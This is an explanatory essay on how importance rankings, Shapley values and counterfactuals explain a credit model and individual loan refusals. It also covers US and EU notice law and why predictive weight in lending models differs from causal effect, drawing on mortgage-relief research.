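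The analyst also has to choose which total to divide among the inputs. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026) divides the variance of the model's predictions instead of the outcome variance the model explains. The two are equal for an ideal model. An overfitted model's predictions vary too much, so the total divided among its inputs would be larger than the outcome variance it explains.

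### Are the Shapley axioms arbitrary?

Supporters of Shapley values often justify them by four axioms. The shares must add up to the total, interchangeable inputs must get equal shares, an input that never adds anything must get zero, and when two totals are added together, each input's share must be the sum of its two separate shares. Shapley proved that only his formula satisfies all four.

Verdinelli and Wasserman doubt that these axioms suit statistical models. Most of the submodels in the average predict badly, and nobody would use them. In the example, a third of the weight for savings goes to adding them to a model with no inputs. It is also not obvious that importance should add up to a total when inputs interact. They also object that a Shapley value has no direct meaning. A drop-column score of 0.03 is the accuracy lost by removing savings, but no single change to the model lowers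 accuracy by the Shapley value of 0.26. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) adds, citing counterexamples by Fryer, Strümke and Nguyen, that the axioms do not guarantee a good choice of inputs for a smaller model.

Defenders of Shapley importance point to the case of two inputs that are near-copies of each other. Drop-column importance gives both almost nothing, although each predicts the outcome well, while Shapley importance gives both the same positive value. Verdinelli and Wasserman accept this but question whether it solves the problem. A more general reply to the charge of arbitrariness is that the other measures also depend on a choice. Drop-column importance measures an input's contribution only when it joins the model last, and testing an input on its own measures its contribution only when it joins first. Shapley's formula gives every position equal weight.

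That reply shows that Shapley values are no more arbitrary than the alternatives, but it doesn't show that equal weights suit a lender's question. The shares still depend on how many near-copies of a variable the file contains. Like the idealised impurity-based scores in the previous section, they would rank debt burden first if the file had four wealth variables. Treating wealth as a single player restores its share to about 0.5, but the lender again has to choose the groups.

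Bénard and colleagues recommend the drop-column loss for finding a small set of inputs that predicts well, because it shows which inputs the model can do without. They recommend Shapley shares for ranking every influential input for experts to study, because two nearly identical inputs may mean different things to those experts. In a bank, the modeller who trims the scorecard and the analyst who explains it could therefore legitimately publish opposite rankings.

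### How the methods compare in tests

Reyero Lobo and colleagues compared about a dozen measures on 5,000 simulated observations with ten correlated inputs, five of which had no effect of their own. They repeated each experiment at least 50 times, mainly with gradient boosting, another method that combines decision trees, and got similar results with random forests. The measures that target the drop-column loss gave similar scores whether computed by retraining, shuffling or averaging, though retraining gave the most variable scores. Only the realistic-value version of Shapley shares and the measures that test inputs one at a time gave scores above zero to inputs with no effect of their own.

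Ordinary shuffling also gave the useless input a score of about zero, although it inflated such scores in the simulations by Hooker and colleagues. Neighbouring inputs had a correlation of 0.6 here, compared with 0.9 in the earlier test, which had only 200 observations. A forest is more likely to learn to ignore a useless input when it has more data and the inputs are less correlated.

Importance measures are harder to judge on real data because nobody knows the correct answer. On a bike rental dataset, Reyero Lobo and colleagues found that every measure designed to ignore redundant inputs gave the year a score of zero, and concluded that the year was unimportant. After their own bike rental test, Hooker and Mentch warned that an analyst who picked temperature over the year, as ordinary shuffling suggests, might harm later analysis.

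Researchers also disagree about what a good measure should do. *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects* (2025) rejects conditional shuffling because the scores of two influential inputs fall to zero as their correlation approaches 1. It also rejects a related Shapley measure, based on how much an input's shares vary across individual predictions, because an input absent from the model can score nearly as high as the one the model uses. Reyero Lobo and colleagues accept the objection to the Shapley measure but not the one to conditional shuffling. In their house price example, the number of rooms and the floor area overlap, so someone interested in unique contributions may want both scores to fall, while someone interested only in prediction may not.

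### Stating the question and the groups

Verdinelli and Wasserman quote other statisticians as saying "there is no ground truth for variable importance". More data or a better forest would make each score in the opening table more precise, but the rankings would still differ. A lender that publishes an importance ranking therefore has to say what the ranking measures and which inputs are grouped. In the example, the lender could accurately say that savings add 0.03 to the variance explained once home equity and debt burden are known, savings and home equity together add 0.52, and debt burden adds 0.16.

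## From a ranking of the whole model to the reasons for one refusal

A lender can say exactly what its importance ranking measures and still have no answer for an applicant who asks why it turned her down. Take the linear score from the comparison of importance measures, with its coefficients rounded:

score = 0.37 × savings + 0.37 × home equity + 0.40 × debt burden

As before, 0 is the average applicant on each input, and a negative debt burden means heavier debts than average. The lender refuses anyone who scores below −0.4. If the inputs follow bell curves, it refuses about 31% of applicants.

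### Refused in spite of her savings

One applicant is at +1 on savings, +1 on home equity and −3 on debt burden. She scores 0.37 + 0.37 − 1.20 = −0.46, so the lender refuses her. With average debts she would have scored 0.74 and got the loan. Only her debts lowered her score, but block shuffling ranks wealth as about three times as important as debt burden in this model. A lender that took its reason from that ranking would in effect tell her that she had too little wealth, even though her wealth raised her score.

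Under the same bell-curve assumption, only about 6% of refused applicants have above-average wealth, as she does. But for about 25%, debts lower the score more than savings and home equity do together, so a notice that always gave wealth as the main reason would be wrong for them. Ordinary shuffling, one input at a time, ranks debt burden first. That fits her case but would be wrong for an applicant with light debts and no savings.

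Consumers already see rankings of this kind. Albanesi and Vamossy (2024), in *Credit Scores*, report the usual marketing figures for a US credit score: payment history explains about 35% of the variation in scores, amounts owed 30%, length of credit history 15%, and new credit and credit mix 10% each. Someone who opened her first card four months ago and has paid every bill on time may have a low score for reasons other than payment history, even though payment history ranks first.

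The percentages also apply to only one model. Albanesi and Vamossy built a different one, combining a neural network with boosted trees, from the credit bureau records of a million households. In their model, amounts owed explained 49% of the variation in how consumers rank, and length of credit history only 8%. The records include no information on assets, so low savings could not be a reason for a refusal based on either model.

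### Applicants near the cutoff

A ranking counts every applicant equally, including the many whose outcome was never in doubt. Suppose a forest scores applicants by their chance of repaying, and the cutoff is 0.70:

| Applicants | Share of all applicants | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Light debts, high savings | 40% | 0.99 |
| Light debts, low savings | 40% | 0.85 |
| Heavy debts, no missed payments | 10% | 0.75 |
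| Heavy debts, past missed payments | 10% | 0.65 |

If the scores are accurate and the inputs are independent, permutation importance with squared error is 0.018 for debts, 0.008 for savings and 0.001 for missed payments. Savings rank well above missed payments, but they never change a decision, because everyone with light debts gets a loan whatever they have saved. Among people with heavy debts, the decision depends only on missed payments.

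To rank inputs by their effect on decisions, a modeller can shuffle each one and count how many outcomes flip. In this example, shuffling debts reverses 16% of decisions, shuffling missed payments 10%, and shuffling savings none. That ranking depends on the cutoff. At 0.90, the lender would accept only the first group, and savings would decide the outcome for everyone with light debts. Even this ranking describes the whole pool, so it cannot give the reason for one refusal.

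### Choosing a reference applicant

To find the reasons for one refusal on a traditional scorecard, a lender compares the applicant's points on each input with a reference value and reports the inputs with the largest shortfalls. The official commentary on the US notice rule, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB)'s *Comment for 1002.9*, describes two acceptable references, the average points of all applicants and the average points of applicants who scored at or slightly above the cutoff.

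In the linear example, people right at the cutoff average −0.41 on savings, −0.41 on home equity and −0.24 on debt burden. Consider a second applicant, at −0.7 on savings, −0.4 on home equity and −0.6 on debt burden:

| Input | Points compared with all applicants | Points compared with applicants at the cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| Savings | −0.259 | −0.106 |
| Home equity | −0.148 | +0.005 |
| Debt burden | −0.240 | −0.146 |
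| Total | −0.647 | −0.247 |

When she is compared with everyone, the main reason for her refusal is savings, followed by debts and then home equity. When she is compared with people who were barely approved for a loan, the main reason is debts, and home equity is not a reason. The model, the applicant and the decision are the same in both columns.

The cutoff comparison is easier to defend as an explanation of the decision, because its points add up to the 0.247 by which she fell short. The average over all applicants includes many people far above the cutoff, most of them wealthy, so it makes moderate wealth look like a bigger shortfall. The choice makes no difference for the applicant with debts of −3, because debt burden is her only shortfall under either method.

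Dividing importance among related variables also affects the reasons for an individual refusal. For someone at −1 on every input, savings subtract 0.70 points and debts 0.40 if savings are the only wealth variable. Once the lender adds home equity, savings and home equity subtract 0.37 each, and debts become the first reason.

### Shapley values for one applicant

A forest has no coefficients or points, so lenders that use one need another way to divide a score among the inputs. They usually choose Shapley values, which the previous section used to divide a whole model's explained variance. For a single applicant, Shapley values divide the difference between her score and the average score. Each input's share is the change in the expected score when its value becomes known.

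Of the 1,000 past borrowers used to grow the tree, 80% repaid. The repayment rate was 55% among those with low savings and heavy debts, 80% among those with low savings and light debts, and 88% among everyone else. For an applicant with low savings and heavy debts, the tree therefore predicts a 55% chance of repayment, which is 25 points below average.

If we learn her savings first, the expected score falls from 80% to 67.5%, then to 55% when we learn her debts, so each input lowers it by 12.5 points. If we learn her debts first, the score falls by 5 points to 75%, and learning her savings lowers it by the other 20. Averaged over the two orders, savings account for 16.25 points of the drop and debts for 8.75.

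Any such calculation needs a rule for the inputs that are still unknown. Software for tree models commonly offers two:

- The interventional version fills in the unknown inputs with the values of reference applicants, whatever the known inputs are.
- The path-dependent version uses no reference applicants. When a tree splits on an unknown input, the computer follows both branches and weights them by the number of training borrowers who went each way.

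These agree in the example above, where savings and debts are independent, but they differ when inputs are correlated. Of the 100 borrowers described earlier, 43 were high on both savings and home equity, 43 were low on both, and 14 were high on only one. Suppose a tree splits on savings first and then splits the low savers by home equity. It predicts 90% for high savers, 80% for low savers with high home equity, and 60% for people low on both. The average prediction is 76.4%, so there is a 16.4-point gap to explain for an applicant who is low on both.

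| Version | Savings | Home equity |
|---|---|---|
| Interventional | −10.7 | −5.7 |
| Path-dependent | −14.3 | −2.1 |

The gap comes from how the two versions estimate her score from her savings alone. The interventional version averages over the home equity of all 100 borrowers, half of whom have a lot, and gets 70%. The path-dependent version averages over only the 50 low savers, 43 of whom have little home equity, and gets 62.8%. If her recent loan applications had also lowered her score by 4 points, home equity would be her second reason under the interventional version and her third under the path-dependent one.

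Neither version is clearly better. The interventional one describes what the fitted model does with its inputs, but it scores unlikely combinations of inputs, as ordinary shuffling does. The path-dependent one accounts for the correlation only when the unknown input is below the known one in the tree. If the tree had split on home equity first, the shares would have been different, and the order of splits between near-copies is partly luck. The path-dependent version also has a fixed reference group, the borrowers the forest trained on, whom the old lending policy accepted, rather than the people who apply.

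The interventional version lets the lender choose the reference group. For a linear score, using all applicants as the reference group gives the first column of points in the earlier table, and using applicants at the cutoff gives the second. This choice, which the CFPB commentary discusses openly, can therefore end up as a software setting.

Another variant fills in unknown inputs only with values that are realistic given all the known ones. It can give a share to an input the model never uses, as can happen with shares for a whole model. That makes it unsuitable for refusal notices in the US, where the reasons must relate only to factors the system actually scored.

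### The smallest change that would reverse the decision

A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the applicant's data that would have led to approval. It requires only a way to measure the size of a change, not a reference applicant.

The applicant at +1, +1 and −3 missed the cutoff by 0.06. She would have reached it with debts lighter by 0.15 standard deviations, or with either savings or home equity higher by 0.16. These figures are useful if she wants to apply again, but her savings and home equity were already helping her. If the refusal letter says "savings", she will assume that hers were low, when they were well above average.

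The main difference between comparisons and counterfactuals is that a comparison shows where an applicant was weak, while a counterfactual shows what change would have been enough for approval. That change can be an improvement in something she was already strong in. Near the cutoff, a small improvement in almost any input would be enough, so the smallest such change does little to explain why she was refused.

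Forests add another difficulty because their scores move in steps. In the tree for 1,000 borrowers, the first split is at savings of −0.3. If an applicant with heavy debts raises their savings from −0.31 to −0.29, the prediction jumps from 55% to 88%. Averaging hundreds of trees smooths out most of these jumps, but a search for the smallest change will still pick out the ones that remain.

The explanation can also depend on how the lender scales the inputs, because the scale determines whether $2,000 more in savings counts as a smaller change than one percentage point off the debt-to-income ratio. Some inputs, such as a past bankruptcy, cannot change, so a search has to exclude them or it will give advice nobody can follow.

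Changing one input can also change another. Suppose the first applicant pays down her debts out of her savings, improving her debt burden by the required 0.15 and lowering her savings by 0.2. The lower debt burden adds 0.06 to her score, but the lower savings subtract 0.074, so the lender refuses her again. A counterfactual that holds everything else fixed describes how the model responds to a change, but it doesn't predict what will happen when she acts on it.

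### Tests on underwriting models

The methods can disagree, so it matters whether they are reliable on real lending models. *Explainability & Fairness in Machine Learning for Credit Underwriting* (2023) draws on tests run by FinRegLab, a non-profit research centre, with Laura Blattner and Jann Spiess of the Stanford Graduate School of Business. Seven companies took part, including Zest AI, Fiddler AI and H2O.ai. The tests covered explanation tools for writing individual disclosures to consumers, managing fair-lending risks and overseeing models generally.

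Some of the tools gave reliable information about important aspects of how a model behaved, but none was best at every task. FinRegLab concluded that a lender has to choose a tool that suits its model and task, and interpret the output with knowledge of the underlying data. It also found that lenders, regulators and consumer advocates still disagree about whether after-the-fact explanations are good enough to replace what people could see directly in a simpler model.

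FinRegLab's findings contradict the claim that nobody can explain a complex credit model, but they don't support a lender's using the output of one software package for everything. Companies that took part in the project sell explanation tools, and JPMorgan Chase was among its funders, though FinRegLab describes its analysis as independent.

A lender can check the reasons in a notice by rescoring the applicant. If the notice gives debts and savings as the reasons, the lender can set those two inputs to the reference values and compare the gain in score with the gain from changing two other inputs instead. If the other two raise the score more, the listed reasons do not describe the model. The check cannot show which reference group to use, because each list will pass when the lender tests it against the reference group used to produce it.

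### The reasons US mortgage lenders report

Refusal reasons can also fail to match the data when people choose them. In *Lender-reported reasons for mortgage denials don’t explain racial disparities*, Horowitz, Ky and Starling (2024) used confidential HMDA records from 2018 to 2021 at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis. For each denial, a lender reports up to four reasons, chosen from eight standard ones or "other". Lenders gave a single reason for about 85% of the denied applications.

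Lenders cited the debt-to-income ratio in 14.1% of denials overall, 18.8% for Black applicants and 16.8% for Latino applicants. Higher ratios should account for some of the difference, so Horowitz and colleagues compared denied applicants with similar ratios, credit scores, incomes, loan amounts and loan-to-value ratios. Lenders were 2.5 percentage points more likely to cite the debt ratio for a Black applicant than for a similar White applicant, and 0.6 points more likely for a Latino applicant. There was no difference for Asian applicants.

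Lenders might treat two applicants with the same debt ratio differently if the new mortgage makes up a different share of it. Horowitz and colleagues tested this innocent explanation by estimating mortgage payments, and found no large difference in that share between Black and White applicants. Savings could be another explanation, since a lender may overlook a high debt ratio when an applicant has large reserves, and HMDA does not record wealth. The recorded debt ratios cannot account for how often lenders cite them as the reason for refusal, but this does not prove that lenders gave false reasons.

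The "other" category, used in 15.5% of denials, is even less informative. More than 28% of those explanations contained words such as "requested", "credit" or "terms", often to say that the lender does not grant credit on the terms requested. A modeller who trained a forest on these reasons, or used them to check its explanations, would inherit these problems.

### US law: specific principal reasons

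Under Regulation B, a US lender must notify an applicant of its decision within 30 days of receiving a complete application. If it refuses, it must state its specific reasons or tell her she can ask for them. The CFPB's *§ 1002.9 Notifications* requires the principal reasons. It is not enough for the lender to say that she failed to reach a qualifying score or did not meet its internal standards.

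Under the commentary, the reasons must accurately describe factors that the lender actually considered or scored, and the lender may not leave out any principal reason. Giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant. The lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against her, so "length of residence" is enough. It must give the real reason, such as the age of a car, even if the connection to creditworthiness is unclear.

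When a lender combines a score with human judgement, the reasons for a refusal must come from the stage that the applicant failed. If she passed the forest's scoring and a loan officer then refused her, the reasons must come from the officer's review, and even a perfect explanation of the forest would not supply them. If her score fell in a grey band and the officer then refused her, the reasons must come from both stages.

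A global importance ranking cannot meet this standard. It would give every refused applicant the same list, and for the applicant at +1, +1 and −3 the list would include two factors that counted in her favour. Individual Shapley values come much closer to meeting it. The commentary does not mention them, but it allows any method whose results are substantially similar to those of its two comparisons with other applicants. For a linear score, interventional Shapley values can reproduce the results of either comparison. A smallest-change counterfactual is harder to justify under the commentary, because for that applicant it can list savings as a reason, which neither comparison would.

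The bureau once gave more specific guidance on complex models. In May 2022, the CFPB (2022) announced a circular confirming that lenders must give specific reasons even when they rely on complex algorithms. *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023–03* later covered how lenders with complex models use the regulation's sample forms. The bureau withdrew both circulars on May 12, 2025, according to its list of *Withdrawn Guidance*.

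The duty to give specific reasons survived the withdrawal, because the regulation and its commentary on reasons remain in place. The 2022 announcement had presented the circular as a reminder of what the regulation already required. The bureau did amend Regulation B in April 2026, mainly its provisions on discrimination, effective July 21, according to the Government Accountability Office's report to Congress. The bureau's summary of the changes, on its page for *12 CFR Part 1002*, lists none to the notice rules. A lender that uses a forest in December 2026 must therefore give specific reasons, like one that uses a paper scorecard, but it has less official guidance on how to produce them.

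### EU law: an explanation the applicant can use

Europe's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in decisions based solely on automated processing. The Court of Justice of the European Union interpreted that phrase for credit assessments in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025).

A mobile phone company refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet found her not creditworthy. When she asked for an explanation, Dun & Bradstreet told her it had given certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting". The information it sent her even suggested her credit standing was very good.

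The court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data to reach the result. The explanation has to be concise and intelligible, so neither a complex formula nor a description of every step would be enough, and it has to allow her to contest the decision. The court added that a national court could accept a counterfactual explanation as sufficient, which would tell her how far different personal data would have changed the result.

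Trade secrets do not override the right. A firm that claims a trade secret must show the information to a regulator or a court, which weighs the interests on both sides. According to the court's press summary, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the ruling binds other national courts that face a similar issue.

"Equal weighting" describes the whole model, much like an importance ranking in which every input ties. An Austrian court had already found that this description did not let the customer understand how her score came about. A more detailed ranking could form part of an explanation, since it shows which kinds of data count most, but the applicant would still not know how her own data affected her score.

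Article 86 of the EU's AI Act is broader in one respect, because it also covers decisions that are not fully automated. It gives people a right to clear and meaningful explanations of the role a high-risk AI system played in a decision that significantly affects them, and of the main elements of that decision. It applies only where EU law does not already provide such a right. The industry federation Leaseurope points out that Annex III, the Act's list of high-risk uses, includes systems for judging people's creditworthiness.

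It is debatable whether a refused applicant can rely on Article 86 in December 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, an amending law of July 2026, postponed the main duties for systems in Annex III to December 2, 2027. It postponed only Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III, and Article 86 is in Chapter IX. Under the amended *Article 113*, as reproduced by the company Holistic AI, provisions without a special date have applied since August 2, 2026. But the rule that classifies Annex III uses as high-risk was postponed, so a lender could argue that it has no high-risk system until that rule applies. An applicant could reply that Article 86 refers to Annex III directly.

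A global ranking might help describe the role of the system, but the main elements of a decision about one person have to include what counted for or against her.

The newest duty comes from the EU's 2023 Consumer Credit Directive. Member states must apply their national versions from November 20, 2026. The directive covers most consumer loans up to €100,000 but not mortgages. When a creditworthiness assessment involves automated processing, the consumer can ask for a clear explanation of the assessment, including the logic of the processing and its effect on the decision. She can also give her own view and have a person review the result. A ranking describes the logic in general terms but not the effect on her decision. For the applicant at +1, +1 and −3, the effect was that her debts took away 1.20 points and her wealth added back 0.74.

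## Why predictive weight is not causal effect

The points in the last example show how each input moved one applicant's score, but not whether she would repay more reliably if she had less debt or more savings. That depends on what causes repayment. Two lenders can have identical records and fit identical forests even though savings prevent default among one lender's customers and have no effect on default among the other's.

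### Two worlds with the same data

Suppose a lender has records of 1,200 past borrowers, with savings as the only input. Of the 600 high savers, 60 defaulted (10%), and of the 600 low savers, 180 did (30%). These are the same rates as in the earlier savings tree.

In the first world, savings prevent default, because a household with money in the bank can keep paying when the car breaks down. High and low savers are alike in everything else that affects repayment. If a charity gave every low saver enough money to become a high saver, the low savers' default rate would fall to 10%, preventing 120 defaults.

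In the second world, savings have no effect. A steady job makes people more likely to save and more likely to repay, and the lender does not record jobs:

| | High savers | Low savers | Default rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady job | 500 (25 defaults) | 100 (5 defaults) | 5% |
| No steady job | 100 (35 defaults) | 500 (175 defaults) | 35% |
| All borrowers | 600 (60 defaults) | 600 (180 defaults) | 20% |

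Here the charity's gift would prevent no defaults, because the low savers would still have the same jobs.

The lender's file is the same in both worlds, so its forest is the same too, and savings have a permutation importance of 0.02 in each. Conditional shuffling, retraining or Shapley values would not help, because each starts from the same file. Adding a million more borrowers of the same kind would not help either. *Causal Feature Learning in the Social Sciences* (Huang, Lu and Tolbert, 2025) makes the general point that observational data, meaning records of what happened without anyone assigning the inputs, usually fit many different causal structures. To tell the two worlds apart, someone would have to give money to a random half of the low savers and compare the halves, or find a situation close to such an experiment.

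### When prediction is enough

A lender can reply that it needs only the applicant's probability of repaying to decide whether to lend to her on these terms. High savers default at a rate of 10% in both worlds, so the same cutoff produces the same losses. Zhao and Hastie (2019), in *Causal Interpretations of Black-Box Models*, treat prediction and learning how nature works as separate goals of data analysis, and models such as forests often predict very well. US notice rules do not require a causal link either.

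This defence works as long as new applicants resemble the old ones and nobody intervenes to change the inputs. Suppose that in the second world a government grant turns every low saver into a high saver. The model then predicts that 10% of all borrowers will default, but 20% do. The lender would have a similar problem if applicants learned that savings affect the decision and borrowed from relatives to raise their balances for a month.

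Lenders also change inputs themselves when they set a loan's size or conditions. Zhao and Hastie recount a medical case from Caruana and colleagues, whose model learned that pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die. The pattern was real, but it arose because hospitals sent those patients straight to intensive care. Using the model to decide who could go home would have endangered them. Similarly, if a lender asks everyone with a past bankruptcy for a guarantor, those borrowers may rarely default, and a forest may associate bankruptcy with lower risk. A lender that dropped the guarantors on that evidence would lose money.

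### Where weight and effect part

The steady job in the second world is a common cause, or confounder, because it affects both the input and the outcome. Savings are a proxy for it and would lose all their importance if the lender recorded jobs accurately.

A cause can also rank low because the lender's data measure it poorly. Suppose that losing a job raises a borrower's chance of default by 30 percentage points, and that 5% of borrowers have lost their jobs in half of the regions and 10% in the other half. If the lender knows who has lost a job, that input has a permutation importance of about 0.0125 under squared error. If it knows only the regional rate, its predictions differ by 1.5 points between the two groups of regions, and the importance falls to about 0.0001, even though the effect of job loss is still 30 points.

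Mistaking predictive weight for causal effect has misled research on mortgages. As Ganong and Noel (2023) recount in *Why Do Borrowers Default on Mortgages?*, studies going back to the 1980s found that regional unemployment predicted default only modestly, and Goodman and colleagues titled a 2010 paper "Negative Equity Trumps Unemployment in Predicting Mortgage Defaults". Later work with better measures found a larger role for unemployment.

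Other inputs are results rather than causes. In Zhao and Hastie's example, a student's grade depends on the hours she studied. A teacher can estimate the hours from the grade, but raising the grade does not change how long she studied. Many inputs in credit files are like the grade, including past missed payments. A refused applicant often tries several other lenders, and each application can leave an enquiry on her file, so a count of recent enquiries partly records earlier refusals. Home equity can be a result too, because a wave of defaults lowers local house prices.

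The last problem is that lenders see outcomes only for approved loans. Suppose this time that savings and jobs are unrelated among 400 applicants, with 100 people in each combination of high or low savings and a steady or unsteady job. Default again depends only on jobs, at 5% for people with steady jobs and 35% for the rest. A loan officer checks jobs in an interview but does not record them, and the lender approves anyone who has high savings or a steady job. Among the 200 approved high savers, half have no steady job, and 40 people default (20%). The 100 approved low savers all have steady jobs, and 5 default (5%). A forest trained on these loans would predict more defaults among high savers, although savings have no effect on anyone's risk of default.

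Approval is a collider here, a variable that two others both influence. Looking only at approved applicants creates a link between savings and jobs that did not exist among all applicants. *Causal evidence in health decision making* notes that colliders can arise through missing data, and the repayment records of refused applicants are missing in this way. Adding more approved loans makes the estimate of this false link more precise. The lender could correct for the link by lending to a small random sample of the people it would normally refuse.

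### Forests trained on past approvals

If the forest is trained to predict approval, the ranking describes lenders' choices rather than repayment. Loan officers read the file, so some inputs do cause approvals, but the ranking alone can't identify which ones. Savings might rank high because officers consider them, or because officers consider job history and savings tend to go with it. Advice to save more would help an applicant only in the first case.

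If the data omit something loan officers used, its influence shows up in the inputs correlated with it. HMDA data do not record wealth, so a forest fitted to them can capture any leniency towards applicants with large reserves only through inputs correlated with reserves, such as income. Those inputs would then gain importance that is due to wealth.

### Mortgage relief: cutting the debt or cutting the payment

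After US house prices collapsed in the late 2000s, about one in four mortgage borrowers was underwater, owing more than their home was worth. Underwater borrowers defaulted much more often than others. Some economists wanted the government to forgive part of the debt, which would raise borrowers' wealth, while others wanted to reduce monthly payments, which would leave borrowers with more cash. The government's Home Affordable Modification Program, which began in 2009, did some of both. *Liquidity vs. Wealth in Household Debt Obligations* (Ganong and Noel, 2018) used the program's rules to separate the effects of the two.

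Regression discontinuity compares people just on either side of a threshold in the rules. These people should be alike in other respects, so a jump in outcomes at the threshold is probably an effect of the rule.

The first threshold came from a US Treasury formula that estimated whether lenders would gain more from forgiving principal (the amount owed) or from a standard modification. Borrowers just on the forgiveness side of the threshold were 41 percentage points more likely to have principal forgiven than those just on the other side. The second threshold was payments equal to 31% of income. Borrowers below it did not qualify for the government programme and received private modifications instead, which cut payments more, mainly by giving borrowers longer to repay.

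| | Principal cut | Payment cut |
|---|---|---|
| Difference at the threshold | $30,000 more debt forgiven | Payments reduced by a further 18 percentage points |
| Held roughly constant | Monthly payments | Present value of all payments owed |
| Change in default | Less than 1 percentage point | Down 6.0 points, from 31.6% |

The estimate for the principal cut is uncertain, but it rules out a fall in default of more than five points. The Treasury's model, built on historical data, had predicted a fall of 6.6 points at the threshold. Its designers had in effect treated a predictive relationship as causal, and many lenders forgave debt expecting repayments that never came. Even on the most favourable estimate consistent with the data, the government spent $556,000 for each foreclosure it avoided.

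Ganong and Noel suggest two common causes that could have distorted the model's results. Borrowers with little equity had often bought near the height of the boom, when lenders accepted weaker applicants. Falling house prices also coincided with other local economic shocks that could have caused defaults directly.

Ganong and Noel (2023) compared how strongly negative equity predicts mortgage default with how much it causes. They linked mortgage records to bank accounts for 3.2 million borrowers. Underwater borrowers, who owed more than their homes were worth, defaulted at about 4.5 times the rate of others. Controlling for borrower, loan and local characteristics reduced the ratio only to about 3.8. Ganong and Noel then used the fact that house prices consistently swing more with regional cycles in some cities than in others. These swings push some borrowers underwater for reasons that,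 if the method's assumptions hold, are unrelated to their own finances. With this method, they estimated that being underwater raises the default rate by 43%.

If negative equity multiplies the default rate by r, then 1 − 1/r of defaults among underwater borrowers would not have happened without it. That share is 78% using r from the simple comparison, but 30% using r from the causal estimate.

To estimate the role of events such as job loss, Ganong and Noel compared underwater defaulters with defaulters who had positive equity. Negative equity could not have caused the second group's defaults, so their finances show what a default caused by a life event looks like. In the year before default, their monthly income fell by an amount equal to about 93% of a mortgage payment, compared with 87% for underwater defaulters. Ganong and Noel conclude that life events alone caused 70% of underwater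 defaults, life events combined with negative equity caused 24%, and negative equity alone caused 6%.

These studies have limits. The relief programme accepted only people who declared a financial hardship and too little cash to keep paying, which favours an explanation based on cash. The principal cuts usually left borrowers underwater, still unable to clear the debt by selling their homes, and the follow-up lasted about three years. Forgiving enough to restore positive equity might have prevented defaults, at a much higher cost. The blog Naked Capitalism (2018) called the principal test invalid, arguing that the amount forgiven shrinks to zero at the threshold. Ganong and Noel report a $30,000 jump there, and the finding of no effect remains in the published *American Economic Review* version, *Liquidity versus Wealth in Household Debt Obligations* (2020). The 43% estimate is also unsettled.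 With data from an earlier natural experiment on adjustable-rate "option" mortgages, the 2023 study's formula puts the share of underwater defaults due to negative equity at 50%, compared with 30%.

Results differ for other kinds of debt. Dobbie and Song (2020), in *Targeted Debt Relief and the Origins of Financial Distress*, ran an experiment that offered randomly chosen credit card borrowers lower payments immediately, lower interest costs later, or both. The interest cuts improved borrowers' finances even though they took three to five years to arrive, while the immediate payment cuts had no positive effect. When the US government paused student loan payments in 2020, borrowers took on more mortgage, car and card debt instead of avoiding missed payments, according to *Debt Moratoria*. Extra cash does not always prevent default, and a lender cannot assume that an effect found for mortgages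 also holds for card loans.

The mortgage results concern wealth that borrowers could not access. A household can use savings to make next month's payment, but a household that owes more than its home is worth cannot use the home's value. Savings and home equity may be nearly interchangeable as predictors in a forest and still have very different effects on repayment.

### When a model's output can be read causally

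A partial dependence plot shows how a model's average prediction changes with one input. To draw one for savings, the computer sets everyone's savings to the same value, leaves their other inputs alone, averages the predictions, and repeats this for other values:

g(s) = average over applicants of f(s, the applicant's other inputs)

Zhao and Hastie point out that this is the same formula as the back-door adjustment, which the computer scientist Judea Pearl derived for estimating causal effects from observational data. For the plot to show the effect of savings on default, the model has to predict well and the other inputs have to meet two conditions, known together as the back-door criterion:

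1. None of the other inputs is a consequence of savings.
2. The other inputs block every "back-door path", a chain of influences that links savings to default through an arrow pointing into savings. Common causes create such paths.

In the first world, the plot falls from 30% for low savings to 10% for high savings, which is the true effect. The plot shows the same fall in the second world, where the second condition fails because the lender did not record jobs. If the lender adds jobs to the file and the model learns the true pattern, the plot correctly becomes flat at 20%.

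The first condition fails whenever savings work through another input. If savings prevent missed payments on other debts, and those missed payments are in the file, the plot holds them at their recorded values and leaves out that part of the benefit. *Causal Dependence Plots* (2023) proves that partial dependence plots show only the direct effect of an input on the model's output. It proposes a version that lets the other inputs respond, which requires a causal model of how the inputs affect each other. Adding every available input does not solve the problem, because some of them will be consequences or colliders.

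Zhao and Hastie used the Boston housing data to plot predicted house prices against air pollution for a random forest and two other models. Predicted prices barely changed until pollution reached a high level, then dropped. To interpret this as an effect of pollution on prices, they had to assume that pollution does not affect any of the other inputs and that those inputs include all the common causes of pollution and prices. They call their assumptions subjective and say that a common cause missing from the data might still explain the drop.

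### Importance as a causal quantity

Under similar conditions, an importance score also has a causal meaning. Khan, Saarela and Kustra (2025) proved this for permutation importance with squared error in *Marginal and Conditional Importance Measures from Machine Learning Models*. For a yes/no input that is "yes" for half the applicants, the score is half the input's average squared effect. In the first world, high savings lower the probability of default by 0.2, so the formula gives 0.04/2, or 0.02, the same importance that shuffling produced.

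The theorem requires that the file contain all the common causes, which rules out the second world, where the score is 0.02 and the effect is zero. It also requires that every kind of applicant appear with every value of the input, a condition that strongly correlated wealth variables nearly violate. Finally, it assumes the model has learned the true average outcome for every kind of applicant.

Squaring has the advantage that if extra savings helped some borrowers and harmed others equally, the importance would not be zero, even though the average effect would be. But the score still doesn't show whether an input helps or hurts, and it depends on how common the input is, as with bankruptcy and renting. Even a causal ranking of this kind would therefore be a poor guide to which change would help a borrower most.

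In *Graph-based causal variance decompositions*, Saarela and Karvanen (2026) divide explained variance among the inputs. The analyst puts the inputs in order and assigns each one the additional variance it explains beyond those before it. An input's share has a causal meaning if the order runs from causes to consequences and the earlier inputs block its back-door paths. In *Causal Variance Decompositions for Measuring Health Inequalities* (2025), Yu, Liu and colleagues apply a related method to inequalities in health care.

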